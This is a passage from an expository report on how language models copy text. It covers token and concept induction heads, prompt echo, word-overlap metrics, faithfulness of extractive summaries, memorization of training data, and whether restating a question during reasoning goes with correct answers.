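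To find the corresponding heads, the researchers used words that a model reads as several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They built a prompt in two halves that begin with the same run of random tokens. The whole of "waxwing" follows the run in the first half, but only "w" follows it in the second, so the model can predict "ax" by copying. They also made a corrupted prompt, with different tokens in the first half and therefore nothing to copy. Then they recorded one head's output in the intact prompt, at the last random token before the final "w", and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted prompt:

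concept-copying score = average of [P("ax") with the head's output inserted − P("ax") without it]

The next token at that position is "w". A head that copies one token at a time would promote "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely is probably carrying information about the whole word. The average covers 1,024 names and other terms. For the token-copying score, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the very next token.

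Feucht and colleagues used random tokens to test whether the high-scoring concept heads merely copy two tokens ahead, whatever the tokens are. Some heads did promote the second random token, but even the strongest effect was at least three times smaller than the strongest effect for real words and names.

The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads attended to "ane". It makes sense to look for a word's meaning at its last token, because the model hasn't processed the whole word before then.

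The researchers then tested what each kind of head is needed for. Their prompts listed ten words and then began a matching list, which stopped just before the tenth entry. The matching list could hold English translations, synonyms, antonyms, the same words in capitals, or exact copies. One version used random tokens instead of words. The researchers ranked the heads by each score and ablated those at the top, replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary documents. These are the results for Llama-2-7b:

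| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying nonsense | fails | little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little change | large drop |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Putting English words in capitals | little change | little change |

A language model can copy nonsense only through the token route, and it needs the concept route to translate. It can copy an English word through either route, so it can still copy the word if it loses one of them.

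The most striking demonstration uses a sentence from Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*. It opens "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", and its narrator goes on to admit "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb". Given the sentence twice to encourage copying, the intact Llama-2-7b reproduced it exactly. With 32 token heads ablated, about 3% of its heads, the model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and had the narrator "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light". It had lost some of the wording and kept most of the sense. (By Roig's five-word rule for student paraphrases, it would still have been caught copying.)

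This is one example, and the researchers chose 32 because it produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. Other models paraphrased less faithfully. OLMo-2-7b began "I have read his lines again", although the narrator had reread his own comments. So the concept route can reproduce the gist of a sentence but get details wrong, at least in a damaged model.

Another experiment makes it more likely that concept heads carry meaning rather than some subtler feature of spelling. The researchers took the output of these heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced "child" in Chinese. In a follow-up paper, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of the two kinds of head to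 filter the model's internal states, which are lists of numbers. With the concept filter, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" gives a result closest to "Beijing". Such sums were correct 80% of the time with the filter and 47% without it. The token filter worked better for changes in word form, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance", which gives "dancing".

### What a copied sentence leaves hidden

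Premise (2) therefore survives, but it supports less than it seemed to. Repetition *needs* only surface form, yet a model that repeats an English sentence may have used the meanings of its words as well. The output doesn't reveal which route produced it. Llama-2-7b copied English words about as well after losing its concept heads as before, so on this task a correct copy gives a likelihood ratio near 1 between a model with a working concept route and one without. (The model had to copy here. The ratio could be different when a model is free to choose its own words.)

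The concept route is also much less than understanding as defined by the four abilities. Feucht and colleagues studied words and names, not the meaning of whole sentences. A model could carry over the meaning of every word in "The notes were sour because the seam split" without recognizing that the sentence is about a bagpipe.

A model can represent things that appear nowhere in the text it is copying. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The models' internal states at the words of the sentence showed a measurable trace of the unrelated topic. The trace was weaker but still present when the models were told *not* to think about the topic. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) reports a similar result for models that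 produce both text and images. Researchers told Show-o2 to think of an object while copying a neutral sentence, and generated pictures from its internal states as it copied. Some of the pictures showed the object, and 97 of the 105 successes came at the word "the". These experiments show that we can't determine what a model's internal states represent from the words it writes. They don't show how much a model represents when it copies a phrase unprompted, because these models were following an instruction to hold something in mind.

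The dual-route results have limits. They come from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading models and lack the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The separation was clear in the two Llama models, but in OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense. Pythia-6.9b fit the pattern least well, since ablating its *token* heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two routes may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens of text, while the others were trained on at least 2 trillion. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, which include many common English words.

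### Training a model to copy less

If models copy instead of working things out, a model that copies less might have to work out more. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. One learned in the usual way, by predicting every token. The other, called HAPAX, got no training signal from any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the passage, since an induction head could predict it. This rule excluded 31.7% of all tokens from the training signal, which gives some idea of how repetitive ordinary text is and how much a model gains by learning to copy.

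HAPAX was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at copying random sequences. The researchers then gave both models 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and HAPAX 19.5%, so its weaker copying lowered its score only slightly. But in some tasks the right answer appeared among the examples in the prompt. When the researchers excluded those cases, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and HAPAX scored 22.1%.

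This result gives some support to readers who doubt that copied wording shows understanding. The ordinary model evidently got some answers right by copying a likely-looking answer from the prompt, and a model less able to copy did better when copying no longer helped. This doesn't show that models that copy well understand poorly. Both models were small and usually wrong, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each, though a pair with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

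### When copying takes over the reply

Prompt echo is the most obvious way copying goes wrong. Okulska and colleagues investigated whether it was caused by memorization of training text or by the copying mechanism. They used two sets of prompts that tend to produce echoes. The first contained only texts that had been copied from at least once in ten tries by the same model that wrote them. The second consisted of the models' recycled replies. When words were sampled randomly, echo rates in the full-precision models ranged from 0.05% to 1.63% on the first set and from 0.01% to 8.95% on the second. Gemma 3n E4B had the highest rate, but none of its echoes on the second set reproduced the whole prompt.

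To test for memorization, the researchers searched the public training data of two model families for the first five words of each prompt. For OLMo, they found a match for 32.6% of the prompts that had produced echoes and 9.4% of those that had not. For SmolLM, the gap was smaller, at 26.3% and 18.0%. A five-word match is weak evidence of memorization because many texts begin with the same words. About two-thirds of OLMo's echoing prompts had no match, so memorization may make echoes more likely but can't explain most of them.

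The copying mechanism explains more. The researchers took 128 prompts that had not produced an echo in screening, forced each reply to begin with the prompt's first few tokens, and then let the model continue freely.

| Forced tokens | Gemma 3n E4B | Qwen3.5 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | OLMo-2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16.1% | 12.7% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 24.3% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 39.9% | 39.8% | 20.2% | 7.9% |

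An induction head would produce this pattern. It needs a match between what the model has just written and something in the prompt. A few copied tokens provide that match, and each further copied token extends it.

Ablation supports the same explanation. The researchers ranked heads by how strongly they behaved like induction heads on random tokens, then disabled the top eight. Gemma's echo rate over both sets of prompts fell from 4.97% to 0.01%, or from 764 echoes in 15,360 replies to one. Disabling 16 random heads left it at 4.65%. The control was less clean in Llama 3.2 3B, where disabling random heads cut the rate from 0.62% to 0.28%, but disabling the eight copying heads cut it to 0.05%. The researchers scored these replies only for echoes, so we don't know whether the models' answers improved. They also didn't establish what makes a model copy the first few tokens.

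These results do not extend to a good answer that borrows a phrase. The reply about the water bill begins with "If", so Okulska and colleagues would not count it as an echo. Without the "If", it would probably pass their threshold of 40% of the prompt's tokens, so the threshold has little to do with the quality of an answer. Their models were also small, from 1 to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads probably help to produce the borrowed phrase too, as they help with quoting a contract or repeating a variable name in code. But the water-bill reply stops copying after "came" and turns to what the user should do, while an echo copies from the first word and carries on. Finding induction heads at work in both cases would not show whether the model understood the complaint.

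### Exact copying depends on architecture

Some language models are bad at copying because, like the designs that came before the transformer, they compress the prompt into a memory of fixed size. This limitation has little to do with understanding. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that such a memory limits how many strings a model can copy. A memory with S possible states can lead to at most S different copies. D possible tokens can form D^L strings of length L, so the model can copy at most a fraction S/D^L of them correctly. For example, a 40-bit memory has about 1.1 trillion states, but there are about 141 trillion ten-letter strings, so the model would fail on more than 99% of them. A transformer avoids this limit because its working memory grows with the prompt.

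Real fixed-memory models have far more than 40 bits of memory, but they still copied poorly when Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba, a fixed-memory design, with Pythia transformers. The models were given a phone book of at least 70 entries and asked for one number. The smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, even though Mamba was slightly better at predicting ordinary text. In this comparison, copying accuracy reflected the type of memory rather than the model's general ability.

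The same researchers also had the models copy passages of English before and after shuffling the words. Both transformers and Mamba copied the shuffled passages less well, and Mamba declined more. Mamba's larger decline resembles sentence-repetition tests for children, in which limited memory forces the child to rely on knowledge of the language. The transformers' decline is more surprising, since token matching should work about as well on shuffled words. The concept route or familiarity with English word order might explain it.

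Many recent models are hybrids that combine attention with a fixed-size recurrent memory because, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the fixed-size part is poor at recalling details from the text. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested the two memories separately in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They had each model read a text, then erased one memory before asking a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up an item with only the attention memory, but scored zero with only the recurrent memory. The recurrent memory did preserve a sort of gist. After a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", the models tended to report having seen "sleep", which was not there.

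In one of their examples, the text said to answer only in French. After the researchers erased the recurrent memory and left only the attention memory, the model replied to a greeting with "Hello!", but when asked which language it should use, it answered "French". It could retrieve the words of the instruction without following it. Erasing a memory puts a model in a state that does not occur in normal use, so this result might have been an artefact. To check, the researchers combined the attention memory from one text with the recurrent memory from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first text and was in the language requested by the second. Repeating an instruction and following it can thus depend on different parts of a model, although these parts normally work together in an undamaged hybrid.

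Transformers have trouble with exact copying too. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of two symbols, and to turn lists of a few hundred measurements into Python lists. Accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer inputs, and fell further the more the input repeated itself. In repetitive text, a search for matching context finds too many matches. The researchers think that models combine this search with an attempt to track position, and that neither method is reliable on a long, repetitive string. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models copied random letters almost perfectly but wrote too many or too few letters when the text was a single letter repeated. Models that solve olympiad mathematics can fail at this, so the accuracy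 of a copy is poor evidence of how well a model understands the text.

Ordinary documents cause errors as well, at least in smaller models. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce exact passages from contracts, scientific papers and code. The models sometimes continued past the end of the passage or replaced a token in the middle with a plausible wrong one. In those places, the correct token scored only slightly below the one chosen, whereas correctly copied tokens usually scored far above the alternatives. Such an error can look like deliberate rewording. A copy that replaces a contract's "shall" with "may" is still nearly verbatim, but it gets the meaning wrong.

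## Measuring word overlap

Researchers who study verbatim reuse across thousands of replies use measures of word overlap because a program can count shared words far more easily than it can judge meaning. These measures can miss important changes in meaning. A copy of a contract with one "shall" changed to "may" would score close to 100% on most of them, though that change can make a duty optional. The measures also differ in how long a match has to be and in what total they divide the matches by, so the same reply can look heavily copied on one and original on another.

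### The overlap rate

The overlap rate is the share of n-grams in a reply that also occur in the prompt. A reply of m tokens contains m − n + 1 n-grams, so

overlap rate = (n-grams in the reply that also occur in the prompt) ÷ (m − n + 1)

*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to measure copying in reasoning traces, but the formula works for any output.

The reply "The trial did reduce mortality in older patients" contradicts the prompt "The trial did not reduce mortality in older patients", but most of its 3-grams occur in the prompt. If we count whole words as tokens, the reply has eight tokens and six 3-grams. Four of these occur in the prompt: "the trial did", "reduce mortality in", "mortality in older" and "in older patients". The other two, "trial did reduce" and "did reduce mortality", do not, because the prompt has "not" between "did" and "reduce".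 The overlap rate is 4/6, or 67%.

Another reply, "Older people died just as often with the treatment", has seven 3-grams and shares none of them. It is roughly faithful to the prompt. (Only roughly, because a trial that did not reduce mortality may have increased it.)

Fang and colleagues report the rate for 3-grams to capture the overall amount of copying, and for 10-grams to pick out long passages that a model is very unlikely to share with the prompt by accident. Longer n-grams are also more sensitive to small edits, because changing one word prevents every n-gram that contains it from matching. If a model copies a 30-word sentence and changes a word in the middle, 89% of the 3-grams still match (25 of 28), but only 52% of the 10-grams do (11 of 21).

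The sensible reply about the water bill has an overlap rate of 15% at n = 3, since six of its 41 3-grams come from the user. At n = 10 the rate is zero, because the copied run is only eight words long. The replies about the trial are too short to contain a 10-gram.

The rate also falls as a reply gets longer. A model that repeated the user's question and then added three paragraphs of its own would score low, although most readers would notice the repetition. Okulska and colleagues avoided this by dividing by the prompt's length instead. That measure makes the water-bill reply look like heavy copying, since eight of the user's 12 words reappear in it.

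### Longest shared span, coverage and density

The longest shared span is the longest run of consecutive words that two texts have in common. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) uses it to check whether a model that imitates an author has copied passages from that author's work. The measure is easy to interpret, but it reflects only one passage of the reply.

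Coverage and density come from research on news summaries. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, collected 1.3 million articles from 38 publishers, with the summaries the newsrooms had written for them, and wanted to describe how much each summary borrowed. Their procedure reads the summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run that also occurs in the article, marks that run as a fragment, and continues after it. A word with no match counts as new. For a summary of m words with fragments of lengths f₁, f₂ and so on,

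coverage = (f₁ + f₂ + …) ÷ m

density = (f₁² + f₂² + …) ÷ m

Coverage is the share of a summary's words that belong to a fragment, and density is the average length of the fragment a word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. A ten-word summary with fragments of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. Grusky and colleagues wanted density as well as coverage because a writer can rearrange an article's words to express ideas that are not in it.

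Here are the scores for the two replies about the trial and for two more:

| Reply | Faithful? | Overlap rate (n = 3) | Longest shared span | Coverage | Density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In older patients the trial did not reduce mortality | yes | 71% | 6 words | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| The trial did reduce mortality in older patients | no | 67% | 5 words | 1.0 | 4.25 |
| Older people died just as often with the treatment | roughly | 0% | 1 word | 0.22 | 0.22 |
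| Older people lived longer with the treatment | no | 0% | 1 word | 0.29 | 0.29 |

No column separates the faithful replies from the false ones. Density doesn't solve the problem, because deleting "not" leaves two long fragments intact.

### Overlap that a good answer can't avoid

An overlap rate at n = 3 includes matches that are coincidental or hard to avoid. Anyone who answers a question about the European Court of Human Rights will probably use its name, which adds three matching 3-grams. Technical terms have the same effect, since a doctor has no good synonym for "type 2 diabetes". Fixed phrases such as "as a result of" match by accident. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026), which measures how much of a song or book appears in a large collection of text, ignores runs shorter than five words because so many are coincidences.

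Prompt length also affects measured overlap. In a very short prompt, the name of the subject may be most of the text, so a measure that divides by the prompt's length will show heavy copying whenever the reply names the subject. Short prompts also tend to get short replies, in which a few matches make up a large share. A very long prompt contains so many different n-grams that some will match the reply by chance. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, point out that a 20-word summary in which half the words are new gets the same score whether the source had 100 words or 10,000.

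Some systems show high word overlap because their designers instructed them to copy. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes VerbatimRAG, a question-answering system that returns only passages taken word for word from its source documents, to avoid made-up content. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) defines intermediate designs, including answers that join quotations with a few added words.

Some overlap is unavoidable, so researchers compare the observed overlap with a baseline. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tested whether models had memorized published papers by giving them each paper's title and abstract and asking them to write a paper from these. The study excluded every n-gram that also occurred in the abstract, since the models could have copied it from the prompt. It then compared each generated paper with an unrelated paper from the same collection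 to see how much overlap arises by chance. For two of the models, the longest runs of text shared with the original were entries in reference lists and a table of dataset statistics. Conversation researchers compare replies with unrelated turns for the same reason, as in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026).

An unrelated prompt is a good baseline for fixed phrases but not for names, such as the European Court of Human Rights, because it won't contain them. A different prompt on the same subject also accounts for most technical terms. The best baseline is probably competent people's answers to the same prompt, written under the same instructions. If their answers share 20% of their 3-grams with the prompt and the model's answers share 25%, only the extra five percentage points need an explanation. The human answers also give a rough estimate of how often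 a writer who understands the prompt repeats its words, which is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio.

### Whether copied text is more faithful

A summary or answer is faithful if its source supports everything in it. Systems that copy more from their sources appear to be more faithful on average, whereas we might expect them to be less faithful if copying were a symptom of weak understanding.

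In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted training examples into four groups by coverage and trained a separate version of the summarization model BART on each group. Human raters then judged each version's summaries of 200 articles.

| Training data | News headlines: coverage | News headlines: rated faithful | How-to articles: coverage | How-to articles: rated faithful |
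| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least copying | 50% | 72% | 81% | 68% |
| Second group | 61% | 80% | 85% | 76% |
| Third group | 74% | 87% | 88% | 80% |
| Most copying | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% |

*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in six models' answers to 839 questions about supplied documents. Models with higher coverage and density wrote less unsupported material. But the comparison includes only six models, which differ in many ways besides how much they copy.

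Better evidence comes from making the same model copy more. Iyer and Caragea (2026), in *BLooP*, raised the score of any token that would complete a pair of neighbouring tokens from the source. Raters compared summaries of 50 articles written by Llama 3.1 8B with and without this change. They judged the summary with the change more faithful in 18% of cases, less faithful in 8%, and no different in 74%. Iyer and Caragea call the improvement significant, but it amounts to nine summaries against four. A split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time if the change had no effect.

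Long and colleagues got a larger effect with prompts. When they told DeepSeek-V3 to pick out the relevant sentences and only reorder them, its average faithfulness score was 91 out of 100, compared with 75 for the better of two ordinary prompts. These scores came from automatic checkers and may partly reflect the copying itself. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) treats the correlation between copying and faithfulness scores as spurious. In its experiments on scientific summaries, training a model to prefer heavily copied summaries over reworded ones improved faithfulness scores no more than the average of all the training methods tried (0.131 against 0.133).

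Even a summary made entirely of copied text can mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries by 16 systems that could only select sentences or parts of sentences from a news article. About 30% had at least one problem. One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, that they leave their trash behind, and that an Indian army team therefore planned to collect it. A system copied the sentence about failing climbers and the one beginning "That's why", but omitted the text about trash between them, so the clean-up seemed to be a response to the climbers' failure.

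The 30% figure includes some fairly mild problems, such as a "he" or a "but" with nothing to refer back to. At most 5% of the summaries had either of the two kinds of error that make a summary misrepresent its article. The system with the fewest problems was Lead3, which copies only the first three sentences of every article. Lead3 understands nothing, so a high rate of faithful summaries is not evidence of understanding when a system can achieve it by copying.

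A summary can copy less without becoming less faithful. For each article, Ladhak and colleagues picked the most faithful of the four summaries, preferring the one that copied least. On news headlines, the selected summaries had 64% coverage and 98% faithfulness, compared with 76% and 83% for a model trained on all the data. The 98% is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same human ratings to choose the summaries and to score them. They also trained an automatic selector, which reached 84% faithfulness at 65% coverage, a modest gain in faithfulness over the model with clearly less copying.

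Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of hallucination, meaning content the source does not support. Katwe and colleagues nevertheless propose it as a warning sign. They take the share of word pairs in a summary that do not appear in the source, cube it, and divide by the same figure for a human-written reference. A ratio above 2 counts as a high risk of hallucination. They flagged 22 of 50 news summaries by the model Pegasus, but did not check whether these contained more errors than the others. If we use "Older people died just as often with the treatment" as the reference, the false reply "The trial did reduce mortality in older patients" scores 0.003, far below the threshold.

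Many errors come from mishandling the source in this way rather than adding to it. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 unsupported statements in summaries by capable models. The model had processed the source incorrectly in 83% of them and had brought in an outside fact in 17%.

Word overlap with a correct answer can also be a misleading measure of correctness. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined methods for detecting hallucinations in question answering. The methods looked much better when replies were graded by word overlap with a reference answer than when a language model graded them. The researchers had checked the language model grading procedure against human judgments.

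Faithfulness to a source is also different from truth. Long and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B to copy more, using 365 examples, and tested it on documents that contained false claims. The model gave the document's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method. This is useful for reporting what a document says, but a reader who needs the facts would be worse off.

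### Memorized text

A phrase in a reply can also come from the model's training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) counts a string s as memorized, or "extractable with k tokens of context", if the training data contain a k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model continues p with s when it always chooses the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. No measure of prompt overlap would detect this, because the number is not in the prompt.

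This is a yes-or-no test. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) instead uses the probability that a model produces the passage, which also captures passages it produces only some of the time. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) places related or irrelevant text before p. Some passages remain extractable in every case, but whether others can be extracted, mostly those near the threshold, depends on the surrounding text.

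In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data language models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. They gave models from 2024 3,696 ordinary writing prompts and searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters, discounting whatever a model could have copied from the prompt. On average, 7% to 15% of a model's text fell inside such matches, depending on the model. The share varied more between tasks than between models, and was over 27% for encyclopedia articles and much lower for stories.

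Stories, film reviews and explanations written by people had a median overlap of zero. The average for film reviews was over 7%, mostly because of plagiarism. Of 135 human reviews that overlapped the web by at least 80%, 122 were copies of other reviews.

Some of the models' matches are surely memorized, but others are stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". To estimate how much overlap depends on memorization, Aerni and colleagues asked the models for news articles about events from before and after their training data ended. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, so roughly half of that overlap would probably have occurred without memorization. Overlap also fell when the models were told not to reproduce existing text, from an average of about 16% to about 6% for the Llama 3.1 models, though this instruction can hardly have changed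 how well they understood their subjects.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) tests whether an exact completion proves that a text was in the training data.

1. They trained models from scratch and gave them the first 25 tokens of passages from the training data.
2. They collected the passages whose next 25 tokens a model reproduced exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters had about 152,000 of these.
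3. They deleted these passages from the training data and trained new models on what was left.
4. They gave the new models the same openings.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. Most had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, such as a famous quotation with a word changed. When the researchers also deleted all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the figure fell to about 1%. The remaining completions were mostly predictable text, such as a list of months or a count in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had come up with a deleted passage creatively.

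Other researchers had thought that models could memorize a passage after seeing it once. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined the rare passages that Pythia 6.9B appeared to have memorized and found other explanations:

| Explanation | Share of passages |
| --- | --- |
| A template, with the variable parts usually given in the prompt | 54% |
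| A variant of other text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| A repeating or counting pattern | 17% |
| A combination of common patterns, following a rule given in the prompt | 8% |

In the largest group, reuse of the prompt could be mistaken for memorization. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog describes a list of medical abbreviations that occurred only once in the training data. Pythia could continue the list word for word, but so could a version of the model saved before training had reached it.

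Huang and colleagues also inserted new passages into the training data once and tested the model repeatedly afterwards. At its best, Pythia 6.9B reproduced about 12 tokens in a row, or about five if the researchers had shuffled the passage. In another experiment, with repeated passages, larger models and those further along in training generally memorized longer stretches. Better language models therefore tended to reproduce more of the memorized text exactly.

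*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends a baseline of comparable text that the model never saw in training and so can't have memorized. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token continuations of text it hadn't seen in training about 24% as often as those of text it had. Longer passages are better evidence of memorization because they are harder to guess.

### What each measure licenses

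An overlap rate well above a suitable baseline is evidence that many of a reply's words came from the prompt. A long shared span is evidence that a particular passage did. Coverage measures how much of the reply consists of borrowed words, and density measures how long the borrowed pieces are. Extractability, judged against text the model never saw, is evidence that the words came from the training data.

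These claims are all about where the words came from. They don't show whether the model processed the words' meaning, because Llama-2-7b can copy an English word by either of its two routes and get the same score.

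## Copying the question while reasoning

To test step (3) of the inference, the claim that weak models repeat the user's words more often than strong ones, researchers have to measure something besides word overlap in the same replies, usually whether the final answer was right. A right answer is an imperfect measure of understanding, since a model can understand a problem and still make an arithmetic mistake, but a program can check answers to thousands of problems.

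Most of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer. One study found that these models do better when they restate the question. Another found that copying from the prompt is associated with wrong answers, sometimes strongly. The two findings are compatible, mostly because the wrong answers involved far more copying.

### Why a second copy can help

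A typical transformer language model uses causal attention, which means that its computation at each token can use earlier tokens but not later ones. Suppose a prompt lists fifty names and ends with a request for the 25th. What the model computes at the names cannot depend on the question, because the question comes after them. If the whole prompt appears twice, the second list comes after the first question, so the model can use the question when it processes each name again.

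Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much this limit reduces accuracy. They gave 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters a passage, a question and four possible answers, in two orders. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came first. When it came last, they processed the answers before seeing any evidence for or against them, and averaged 54.5%, about what they scored with no passage.

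Ok and Lee also tested two simpler explanations. The models had not forgotten the options, since they could recall them at least as accurately in the bad order as in the good one. Unfamiliarity with the format could not explain the whole gap either, because five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Older models that read text in both directions showed almost no gap between the two orders (0.02 points). Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy in the bad order by 8.2 points. Letting the models reason step by step cut the gap from 14.7 points to 7.5, which makes sense if a model can use its written reasoning to go over the options again after reading the passage.

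A question can also be too far from the answer. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, studied models that answer questions about images. When the question came before the image, it affected how the model processed the image, but the model used the question very little when answering. In one model, blocking the answer's direct access to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last but did not lower it when the question came first. Putting the question both before and after the image let the model use it both to process the image and to answer. The researchers compare this to a roughly fifty-year-old finding that people understand a passage better when they get the same question before and after it than when they get it only before or only after.

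### Repeating the prompt

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the simplest version of this idea. They sent seven models each prompt either once or twice in a row and asked for an answer without reasoning. The models came from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek and were current in early 2025. The seven sets of problems included science questions, mathematics and two list tasks that the researchers designed. Three of the sets were multiple-choice, and the researchers ran each of those in two orders, with the question before the options and with the options first. That makes ten set-ups for each model, or 70 comparisons.

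Repetition significantly improved accuracy (p < 0.1) in 47 of the 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. If repetition had no effect, we would expect three or four significant gains and as many losses by chance. The largest gains came on the list tasks. On one of these, finding the 25th of fifty names, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21.33% to 97.33%. The researchers designed these tasks to show what repetition could do, so the results somewhat overstate its general benefit. But the list tasks account for only 14 comparisons, so at least 33 of the other 56 also showed significant gains. Multiple-choice questions gained more when the options came first, as the left-to-right explanation predicts. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated words rather than the extra length.

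The effect nearly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, with repetition winning five of 28 comparisons, losing one and tying 22. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because a reasoning trace often begins by repeating parts of the prompt anyway. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on that explanation using models that accept both text and images, since a model can copy text into its trace but not an image. The gain from repeating the text shrank when the models could reason first, while the gain from repeating the image and text together stayed about the same.

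Repeating the question does not always help. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) repeated only the question, three or five times, for five models on three sets of reading questions. The largest gain was six points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In most of their prompts the repeated questions all came after the passage, so the model still processed the passage without having seen the question. This may explain part of the result but not all of it, because accuracy was about the same when they put the question on both sides of the passage. On one of the three sets, most models already scored above 90% with the passage in view, which left little room for improvement. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test of reasoning in 43 languages, repetition helped a GPT model that was not reasoning but did not help Claude Haiku. The benefit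 seems to depend a lot on the model and on whether reading in one direction makes the task harder, as it does for finding a name by its position.

### Restating the question

In those experiments the researchers supplied the second copy, but a reasoning model can write its own by restating the question at the start of its trace. The restatement comes after the original question, so the model can draw on the whole question while writing each word.

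Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, studied how often models restate the question while reasoning and whether doing so goes with right answers. They call a restatement an "Echo of Prompt", which differs from what this report calls prompt echo because the model goes on to solve the problem. They used grade-school word problems from GSM8K and trained a small classifier to find restatements by comparing the question with the first 32 words of the trace. The classifier was right 91% of the time on examples not used in training, and it counts rewording as well as verbatim reuse. In an earlier version of *Echoes as Anchors*, restatements appeared in 71% of traces from a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 78% from Qwen3-8B and 86% from gpt-oss.

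These are the results for 1,319 traces by the DeepSeek-trained Llama, which has 8 billion parameters:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace restates the question | 628 | 357 |
| Trace does not | 191 | 143 |
| Share that restate | 76.7% | 71.4% |

If we use wrong answers as a proxy for weak understanding, the likelihood ratio is 71.4% divided by 76.7%, or 0.93. A restatement would lower the probability that an answer is wrong from 50% to about 48%. This effect is tiny, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if repetition indicated weak understanding. It could hardly have been large, because about three-quarters of all the traces contain a restatement. Even if every wrong trace had restated the question, the ratio would have been only 1.3. Hao and colleagues point out that they did not match the two groups for difficulty, so the model may have restated easier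 problems more often.

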